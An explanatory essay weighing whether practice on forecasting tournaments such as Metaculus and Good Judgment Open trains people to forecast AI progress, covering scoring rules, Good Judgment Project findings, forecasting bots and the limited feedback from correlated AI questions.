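# Forecasting tournaments on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as training for people who forecast AI

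## What does training on forecasting tournaments involve, and who recommends it?

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Two of the best-known online platforms that anyone can join are Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, which is run by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. Both have hosted questions about AI, as well as about politics and world affairs.

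People who want to research AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some high level of capability, such as doing nearly all human work) are sometimes advised to practise on these sites first because they provide feedback. A timelines researcher's probabilities may go unchecked for years. In July 2026, for instance, about 1,900 people had forecast a question on Metaculus about when the first general AI system would be announced. Their combined estimate was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, and nobody could yet tell which of them had reasoned well. A question about the top score on an AI benchmark at the end of the year resolves within months, meaning that its outcome is determined under its written rules, and the forecaster then learns how good the forecast was.

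### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all between events that will happen and events that won't. Suppose 70 out of 100 events happen. Someone who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 60 of the events a 90% chance, and 54 of those happen. They give the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of those happen. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated, and their forecasts are much more useful.

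The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 70% gets 0.21 on those 100 events, and the one who sorts them gets 0.15.

The score also gives people a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who says 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. For a true chance *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is due to luck, and skill can't reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from the true chance, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the forecaster who says 90%.

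Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an obvious rule that isn't proper, in which a person's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who knows that a fair die shows a six about 17% of the time would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%, so practice under this rule would train people to exaggerate.

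### Forecasting on Metaculus

A newcomer picks a question, reads the rules for resolving it and enters a forecast. For a yes/no question, the forecast is a single probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. For a multiple-choice question, it is a probability for each option. If the answer is a number or a date, the forecaster spreads probability across the range of possible values.

A forecast normally stands until the forecaster changes it, and each version counts in proportion to how long it stood. Suppose a yes/no question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who enters 40% on the second day, raises it to 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth and raises it to 80% on the fifth gets daily scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The missed first day counts as zero, so starting early helps a forecaster who expects to score above zero. Updating when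 the news changes also helps.

Those figures are Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with an even spread of probability over all the outcomes. An even spread gets 0 and certainty about the right answer gets 100. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. The table shows both scores for a forecaster who believes the chance is 80%. The Baseline figures come from Metaculus.

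| Probability stated | Baseline score if yes | Baseline score if no | Expected Baseline score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.17 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0.16 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.17 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.20 |

Under both rules, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely does best on average by reporting 80%. Reporting 99% instead worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.04, but on Metaculus it gives them a worse expected score than reporting 50%.

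Metaculus ranks forecasters against each other by Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Everyone can earn Baseline points on an easy question, but a forecaster has to do better than the others on average to earn a positive Peer score. A forecaster's rank in a tournament depends on the sum of their Peer scores over all its questions, with zero for any they skip, and prize money is proportional to the square of that sum.

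Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It beats most individuals, so forecasters could easily get a decent score by copying it. Metaculus therefore hides it for an initial period on many tournament questions. This period is probably the most valuable for someone who is there to learn, because they have to make their own estimate.

The feedback consists of a score on each resolved question, a track record that builds up over time, and Metaculus's leaderboards and medals. If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining days count as zero, so a person who correctly foresaw an early AI milestone may get a low score. A score on any single question is also weak evidence of skill. Forecasters need totals over many questions to judge it, which is a difficulty for people who forecast only AI.

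### Good Judgment Open and the superforecasters

Good Judgment Open works in much the same way for users. More than 100,000 people have forecast there, on questions that the company groups into topical "Challenges". The site uses Brier scores and carries each forecast forward until the user changes it. It adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all the answer options, so scores on a yes/no question range from 0 to 2, double the figures given above. Users can also see how their score compares with the median of all participants' scores.

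Good Judgment Open also offers a route to the title of superforecaster, which Metaculus does not. The first superforecasters emerged from a geopolitical forecasting competition that the US intelligence community funded. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who cofounded Good Judgment, made them famous in a book. The company now has a network of nearly 200 superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, top performers on the public site have a chance to join them.

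A commenter on Bayesian's *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, quotes Good Judgment's fuller criteria. Candidates must forecast on at least 100 questions, over as many years as they like. The company looks most closely at their average accuracy per closed question, but also considers the quality of their comments and how well they get on with others. Those it selects serve three months' probation.

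Bayesian, who posed the question, claims to forecast AI at superforecaster level already but has little interest in geopolitics or US politics, which seem to matter more than AI for earning the superforecaster title. AI forecasters should probably treat the title as a qualification in general forecasting.

### What was open to AI forecasters in late 2026

Most of the AI questions on Metaculus are not part of any tournament, and people can forecast them whenever they like. The site's lists from mid-2026 include several with deadlines at the end of that year. In July, 755 people had forecast the highest score that any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. In the June list, 70 people had forecast whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic AI chips, and 34 had forecast whether a song created by AI would enter the Billboard Hot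 100. The June list also included questions that run to 2030 or later, such as whether the two top AI labs' annual revenue would exceed $1 trillion. Only nine people had forecast that one, so outscoring the others would not be much of a test.

The Metaculus Cup, the main tournament for human forecasters, runs three times a year with new questions every week. Metaculus scheduled the autumn 2026 Cup for August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027, with $5,000 in prizes. The Cup covers general current events, so entrants who want to practise forecasting AI are limited to whatever AI questions come up.

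The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes questions on AI and welcomes newcomers. But its $10,000 in prizes depended on the forecasts standing on January 17. Later forecasts and updates counted only toward Metaculus's general leaderboards. In 2025 Metaculus also ran the AI Pathways Tournament, which focused on AI.

Metaculus's largest and most visible contests with "AI" in the name, the FutureEval tournaments, are for bots that forecast without human help. The rules of the spring 2026 *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which carried $58,000 in prizes, begin with "No human in the loop". A person can enter only by building a bot, which is a different skill from forecasting. The bots are good forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten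 best bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. The Metaculus Cup is for people, and bots may take part but can't win prizes.

One example of an AI forecasting question is Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), which opened on July 18, 2025. According to the background text, the ARC Prize is a competition for AI systems on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, on which humans had collectively scored 100% while AI systems were far behind. Forecasting would close on November 3, and the site would settle the question using the ARC-AGI-2 column of the competition's leaderboard after the organisers announced the winners.

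To answer that question, a forecaster needs a view about which company has the best AI, but also has to think about who will enter this contest and how its leaderboard works. Other questions depend on even finer details in their rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI's highest scoring model be*, which asked about the last day of 2025, excluded any score that the index's publisher had labelled an estimate. Platforms write rules like these because forecasters learn nothing from a question if people can argue about its answer afterwards. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question.

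### The case for practising, and the alternatives

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Misha Yagudin made the most explicit case for this kind of practice in early 2022, when they set up the Impactful Forecasting Prize. They offered $4,000 for the best written reasoning on a selection of Metaculus questions, and named "aspiring generalist researchers" among the people they hoped would enter. They argued that forecasting on important questions improves a person's judgment and research skills, demonstrates those skills to others, helps people find like-minded collaborators, teaches them about the world and can be fun. They also argued that the forecast itself is useful when a real decision depends on the question.

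They had chosen 25 questions, mainly by rating candidates on how important the decisions behind them were, how much a forecast could affect those decisions, how easily a generalist could contribute, and how little work others had done. They also wrote four of their own. Two of these were about performance on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark for AI, three and eighteen years ahead.

Tournament forecasts are scored against what happens, but Lifland and Yagudin judged entries for the prize chiefly by how much the reasoning changed forecasts they had already made. Entrants therefore heard back within weeks, even on a question about 2040, though the feedback was only the opinion of two good forecasters.

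Their evidence was their own experience. Both had forecast for a few years, enjoyed it and built up skills and a track record. By then Yagudin was doing roughly generalist research, and Lifland had seriously considered an opportunity to do the same. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, so at least one person has gone from public forecasting to prominent work on timelines. But one case doesn't show how many people took up forecasting without it leading to similar work, or whether Lifland would have done just as well without it.

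One reader replied to the announcement by suggesting other ways to build research skill. The reader thought the best was probably to summarise and collect earlier work on a topic. Aspiring researchers could also write book reviews, work out their own view of a subject in writing, search an influential paper for errors, or apply for jobs and research training programmes, treating the written answers as practice.

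Lifland conceded most of the point. He thought it 90% likely that one of these alternatives makes more sense than forecasting in the majority of cases, but he still gave a 25% chance that forecasting is the best choice in more cases than any other single activity. His main argument was that the hardest part of any of these exercises is starting and finishing one, and that a leaderboard may be less intimidating than a blank page. He added that forecasting and research overlap, giving the example of a winning entrant who had summarised the relevant parts of several papers before forming a view.

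The platforms also present themselves as places to improve at forecasting. Metaculus' *Why Forecasting?*, a page for first-time visitors, describes forecasting as a skill developed through practice, feedback and the right mindset, and the site as the place to start. An announcement of the Cup invites people to "level up your forecasting skills". Good Judgment likewise describes the users of its public site as honing their skills. Both organisations want more users, so their testimony is weaker than that of Lifland, who was arguing partly against himself.

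None of these recommendations is a rule that people should take part in tournaments before researching AI timelines, but they are the closest statements to one. Lifland and Yagudin had generalist research in mind, and the platforms are discussing forecasting of any kind.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends a different route in *Forecasting research and implementation*. This review covers careers in developing better forecasting methods and getting institutions to use them, a neighbouring field to AI timelines. 80,000 Hours advises readers to gain expertise first, most naturally in a research lab like Tetlock's or a graduate programme, or else by starting a career in government and learning the science on the side. The research route very likely requires a PhD in psychology or a related area. The review's questions for judging personal fit cover doctoral programmes, research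 ideas and influence within a bureaucracy, but not a forecasting record. Metaculus and Good Judgment are listed as organisations to work for. 80,000 Hours also counts calibration training among the techniques that still need stronger evidence that they work.

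## Does tournament practice make people better forecasters?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that the company Good Judgment grew out of. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed with four other university teams in tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The team also ran experiments on its volunteers, who each year forecast 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Those experiments show that a short course makes people more accurate, but the evidence that forecasting itself improves accuracy is much weaker.

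### A course of less than an hour

The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to take a short online course in forecasting and gave the others none. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the two groups over all four years. The trained forecasters had better (lower) Brier scores each year, by about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%, though the paper's summary gives the range as 6 to 11%. On the 0-to-2 scale that Good Judgment Open uses, trained forecasters averaged 0.38 and untrained forecasters 0.42 in the first year, compared with 0.35 and 0.38 in the last.

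The researchers revised the course over time into ten principles called CHAMPS KNOW. The six in CHAMPS are about reasoning with probabilities: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts when the news warrants it, consult mathematical models, review past forecasts, and decide which questions deserve effort. The four in KNOW are about politics, such as knowing what the powerful players want.

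A comparison class is a set of similar cases that gives a forecaster a starting probability. Chang and colleagues use the example of Iraq in 2003, when US intelligence was highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons. About 13% of countries worldwide, and about 17% in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An analyst who started from 17% would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had them.

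In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast they explained. Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores, and the political principles as a group had no measurable association with scores. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the result may also reflect better forecasters thinking of comparison classes more often.

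The four-year comparison covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which is a weakness because those who kept going after the course might differ from those who kept going without it. But *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) also reports a benefit among nearly 1,600 people in the first year, so differences in who dropped out probably don't explain the result.

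The course worked, then, but it was a lesson and not practice. Anyone could spend an hour on something similar without joining a tournament.

### Practice, ability and effort

A person with a good record may have learned from practice, been good from the start, or just worked harder on each question. The researchers could randomise the course because they controlled who saw it. They could not randomise intelligence, and they let volunteers decide how many questions to answer and how often to update. A trial of practice would need to randomly assign one group to forecast for a year while another waited, then have both groups forecast the same new questions. The Good Judgment Project, which was competing in a tournament, did not run such a trial.

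Chang and colleagues measured what they called "targeted practice", the average number of forecasts a person made on each question. They included it in a regression with the course and a combined score from tests of numeracy and reasoning. More negative coefficients in the table mean better accuracy.

| Year | Probability course | Forecasts per question | Cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
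| 2 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

All of these are statistically significant. By this measure, practice mattered almost as much as the course in the first year, but very little in the last two. Together with measures of motivation, these factors explained 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

The number of forecasts someone makes per question mostly measures how often they update. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to an event that does happen, and halfway through the question's life a news report makes it almost certain. If they never change their forecast, their Brier score, averaged over the question's life on the simple 0-to-1 scale, is 0.36. If they raise it to 95% when the report comes out, their score is 0.18. Reading the news halved their score, but they may be no better at forecasting the next question.

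The same problem affects another piece of evidence for practice, that both trained and untrained forecasters became more accurate over each year. Forecasting gets easier as a question nears its end. In Mellers and colleagues' first-year data, the average score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 for forecasts made in a question's first week to 0.31 for those made in its last. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found a similar pattern in a later IARPA tournament, with accuracy rising steadily over the last twelve weeks.

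A better test compares newcomers with people who had already forecast for a year, using a fresh set of questions. Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from experience alone, even though forecasters could see their scores and ranks throughout. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39, while trained veterans averaged 0.34 and trained newcomers 0.35. In the third year, the veterans did slightly worse than the newcomers.

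This is the closest the project came to testing tournament practice, and the result is discouraging, but the test is fairly weak. Some of the third-year newcomers came from rival teams and already had experience. The researchers had also moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group, which made the remaining veterans look a little worse. The second year had only 46 untrained newcomers. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the second-year comparison rules out a benefit from practice as large as the course's, but not a smaller one.

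The evidence that ability affects accuracy is firmer, because both research teams tested people before they made any forecasts. Chang and colleagues found that a combined test score predicted accuracy in all four years. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge and a few background characteristics explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Much of the rest could come from effort, learning or noise.

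### Why the superforecasters stayed good

After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 best performers, the first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that their scores fell back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first-year results had been luck. So forecasting involves skill. But people who were already skilled before the tournament would also have kept scoring well, so this result is little evidence that the superforecasters had learned.

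Surprisingly, the superforecasters didn't slip at all in their second year. Any group of top scorers includes some people who were partly lucky, so even a skilled group should drop back somewhat. When Himmelstein and colleagues split a season's questions into two halves, a person's accuracy in one half correlated with their accuracy in the other at only 0.36 to 0.40. With a correlation of 0.4, a forecaster one standard deviation better than average in the first half can expect to be 0.4 standard deviations better in the second. Their forecasters answered only 14 questions each on average, so the Good Judgment Project's scores were probably steadier. Still, something seems to have helped the superforecasters in their second year.

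The superforecasters may have improved because they were put in elite teams, which someone practising alone on Metaculus doesn't have. The project also randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate in both years. Effort may also have helped, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for the ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions each, against 61. But more frequent updating can't fully explain their lead, because in a question's first week their scores already averaged 0.25, against 0.40 for trained ordinary teams (lower is better). Mellers and colleagues think that people acquired skill faster once they worked with other top performers. That may be right, but the project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who weren't moved to elite teams.

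### How much is calibration worth?

Mellers and colleagues write the Brier score as calibration error, minus discrimination (which they call resolution), plus a term for how unpredictable the events are. Both forecasters in the earlier example of 100 events were perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because of discrimination. The one who always says 70% has zero discrimination and scores the full unpredictability term, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The one who sorts the events has a discrimination of 0.06, which lowers the score to 0.15. Once people are reasonably well calibrated, any large improvement has to come from discrimination.

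The volunteers were reasonably well calibrated even without the course. Their worst mistakes came when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made early in a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time. The course improved both calibration and discrimination, though the statistical evidence was much weaker for calibration. Superforecasters were better at both, and Mellers and colleagues attribute much of their lead to discrimination.

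A researcher at Rethink Priorities has guessed that perfect calibration on trivia questions would improve research by only 0.2 to 1%, and emphasized discrimination instead, which is the ability to tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones. A person can be perfectly calibrated on trivia and still have no idea which of two AI companies will release the better model. The guess isn't based on an experiment, but the general point fits the tournament data.

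I think this is a stronger argument against calibration quizzes than against tournaments. Tournament questions reward discrimination as well as calibration, and forecasters have to do research to do well on them. But the comparison of veterans with newcomers, which used full Brier scores, shows no sign that a year of tournament practice makes people much better at this.

### Training or selection?

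In 2026 a former number-one trader on Manifold argued that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting, on which it had already spent nearly $100 million by the trader's estimate. The trader saw no evidence that trivial markets sharpen people's skills or identify good forecasters, and considered both ideas wishful thinking. The trader also warned that forecasting is fun in a way that makes people feel productive when they aren't.

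The trader's doubt about whether forecasting sharpens skills is hard to answer from the Good Judgment Project's results. There is better evidence than the trader allows that it identifies good forecasters, at least when the questions are serious. Himmelstein and colleagues found that ability tests help predict who will forecast well when there is little track record, but that past accuracy becomes the better predictor as the record grows. Those forecasters were answering questions about geopolitics, whereas the trader's examples of trivial markets included basketball statistics and five-minute movements in the price of bitcoin. A good record on those may be much weaker evidence of skill.

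Defenders of forecasting replied that several good forecasters had gone on to do important work on AI. Lifland's path to *AI 2027* is an example. But we would expect such cases even if practice taught nobody anything, because able people interested in the future would do well at both tournaments and research. Their scores might help them get noticed, but that is a benefit of selection rather than training. To show that practice improved their forecasting, the defenders would need to compare these people with others who were just as able and interested but had spent the time on something else, or at least show that their forecasts improved before they became successful.

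The head of one forecasting research organisation also replied to the trader, accepting many of the criticisms but distinguishing the organisation's work from online forecasting platforms. The defence rested mainly on forecasts that had informed decisions by governments and AI companies, many of them confidential. This is an argument for funding research on forecasting, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an aspiring AI forecaster should practise on Metaculus.

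### What forecasting bots change

Bots have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of ten top bots, on a logarithmic scale. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, they trailed by 1.25, which wasn't statistically significant. The summer gap that Wilson reported was 0.26. The professionals looked stronger as individuals in the spring, when nine of the ten beat every bot, but only four did so in the summer.

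In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

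The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the bots answering different questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also objected that many of the questions were on topics such as sports and climate records, where access to data matters more than judgment, and that bots might be copying the market prices they were shown. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

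Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a reason to resist the comparison, but its complaint about teams is consistent with the Good Judgment Project's experiments. The copying problem is also real, though it doesn't clearly favour the humans. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer who recalculated the scores in August, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had beaten bots by a large margin, but that margin has since disappeared.

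Bots are also doing well in the contests a learner might enter. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, described bots as matching or beating top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised ones. Alexander made an exception for the speed of AI progress, which both bots and top human forecasters have kept underestimating.

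I think a good tournament rank has lost more of its value than the skill behind it has. Employers who want a probability for a short-range question can increasingly get one from a bot in minutes. Ranks are also becoming harder to interpret. De Neufville points out that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Someone could even enter a bot's forecasts as their own, and the leaderboard wouldn't show it.

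The skill is still useful to someone who has to decide whether a forecast makes sense. Bots sometimes misapply probability, put too much weight on their own reasoning or miss connections that another forecaster would make. They have also been weaker on conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens, such as how a new law would affect the pace of AI development. The experts Alexander consulted thought bots were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expected them to improve gradually. Much of the gap on ordinary questions closed in a single year, so I wouldn't count on the superforecasters' advantage lasting long.

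## Do AI questions resolve fast enough, and in large enough numbers, to teach anything?

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had 100 to 150 questions a year to learn from, on many subjects. People who forecast only AI have fewer, and some of the questions they care about most won't resolve for years. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that forecasters can't get through many cycles of predicting, checking and improving on such slow questions.

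Sempere was discussing long-range questions, and the wait is less of a problem for AI questions that resolve within months. But people need many resolved questions to tell a mistake from bad luck, and AI questions often turn out the same way for the same reason, so each one adds less evidence.

### How many questions does it take to notice a mistake?

Suppose a forecaster is overconfident, and only 80% of the events they give a 90% chance happen. After *n* of these forecasts, luck will typically move the observed share away from 80% by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), the standard error. A common rule is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. The gap here is 10 percentage points, so the standard error has to fall to 5 points, which takes 64 forecasts.

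All 64 forecasts must be at about 90%, or at about 10%, which is the same as giving 90% to the event not happening. Someone who answers 50 AI questions in a year might make ten such forecasts, so reaching 64 would take more than six years. After one year, a forecaster who is right only 80% of the time on these forecasts still has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of the ten right and looking well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right and looking overconfident.

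Bigger mistakes show up much sooner. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true only half the time, seven of them are enough to reveal the problem. So a season of AI questions can show that a beginner is badly overconfident, but it can't do much to help someone who is already fairly good make small corrections.

Even a crowd's record on AI is noisy. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its AI questions after critics, using a smaller sample, had called its performance close to chance. On 64 resolved yes/no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. It did better on 88 numerical questions, with 0.096 on a roughly comparable score, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly. Metaculus then simulated the yes/no questions as if the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly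 a quarter of the time. An individual's score on the same number of questions would be noisy too.

### AI outcomes move together

Metaculus' simulation and the figure of 64 both assume that the questions are independent. But one strong new model can raise the top score on several benchmarks and increase its developer's revenue, so a forecaster who got all of those questions right may have made only one good guess.

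If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. The table shows the result for two illustrative correlations.

| Questions answered | Worth at a correlation of 0.01 | Worth at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 8 |
| 64 | 39 | 9 |
| 297 | 75 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

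At a correlation of 0.1, 64 questions give about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of questions gives more than ten independent ones would. Even with ten independent questions, the standard error for our overconfident forecaster is 13 points, which is larger than the mistake they are trying to detect. They would have to wait for another year with different surprises. Someone who answers 50 AI questions in a year mostly learns whether AI moved faster or slower than they expected.

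General questions give cleaner feedback on calibration because an election in one country has little to do with a court ruling in another. They are also easier to find. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers a bot tournament with 297 scored questions, all of which resolved between January and May. A person might not have time to answer that many, but anyone who wants to check their calibration will be able to do so sooner by including questions unrelated to AI.

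The true correlation for AI questions could be higher or lower than 0.1, but their outcomes are clearly correlated. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Prieto thought the biggest misses on computing power came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, which was probably due to pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining. A forecaster could therefore miss several of those questions by failing to foresee the price spike.

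This matters most for someone who leans the same way on every question. Someone who is confident that some things will happen quickly and others slowly will get some of those forecasts right and others wrong in a fast year. Metaculus's Peer scores also help, because a surprise that hurts everyone equally cancels out, but they don't measure calibration.

### What could people learn from forecasting 2025?

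The website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The survey had eleven questions. Five were about benchmark scores, and four were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The other two were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. On the numerical questions, people could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

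| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
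| AI companies' annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Participants' ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%, but the figure varied from 58% to 87% across questions. Between 111 and 149 people gave valid ranges on each question, but all the ranges were judged against the same seven outcomes. If revenue had grown more slowly, the group would have looked better calibrated. Each participant had at most seven ranges to learn from.

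Forecasters could learn even less from the danger ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question would have covered models' ability to persuade people, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

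### When the outcome is a poor guide to the mistake

A forecaster can also draw the wrong lesson because of how a question was set up or resolved. For the revenue question, the organisers gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI later put the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the organisers' figure. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times Epoch AI's figure.

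The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced a model called o3 while the survey was open, and the top score jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% too high. The combined median was very close to the outcome. OpenAI also measured the 24% itself, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower results. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

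The RE-Bench forecast may have succeeded because some scores were missing. The highest reported score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had reported a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and either might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't really comparable. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

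Written reasons make it easier to work out why a forecast was wrong. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people gave for their Cybench forecasts, where the median was 20 points too low. Some people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Both mistakes lead to a low forecast, so someone who had written down only a number would have trouble telling whether to correct their view of AI progress or their view of AI companies.

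### Lessons that reverse

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. Reviewing her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. At first she blamed a misreading. The question was about December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but she had thought it was about revenue for the whole of 2025, which was indeed close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she had simply multiplied the starting figure she was given, so the misreading probably hadn't affected her answer. If that figure was too low, as a friend's research suggested, her forecast was only somewhat pessimistic. Even one of the best forecasters in the survey needed a careful review to learn this much from a single question.

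A forecaster who lowered their benchmark forecasts because of 2025's results would have done badly in 2026. In January Cotra guessed that AI would reach about 80% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September. She also forecast METR's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

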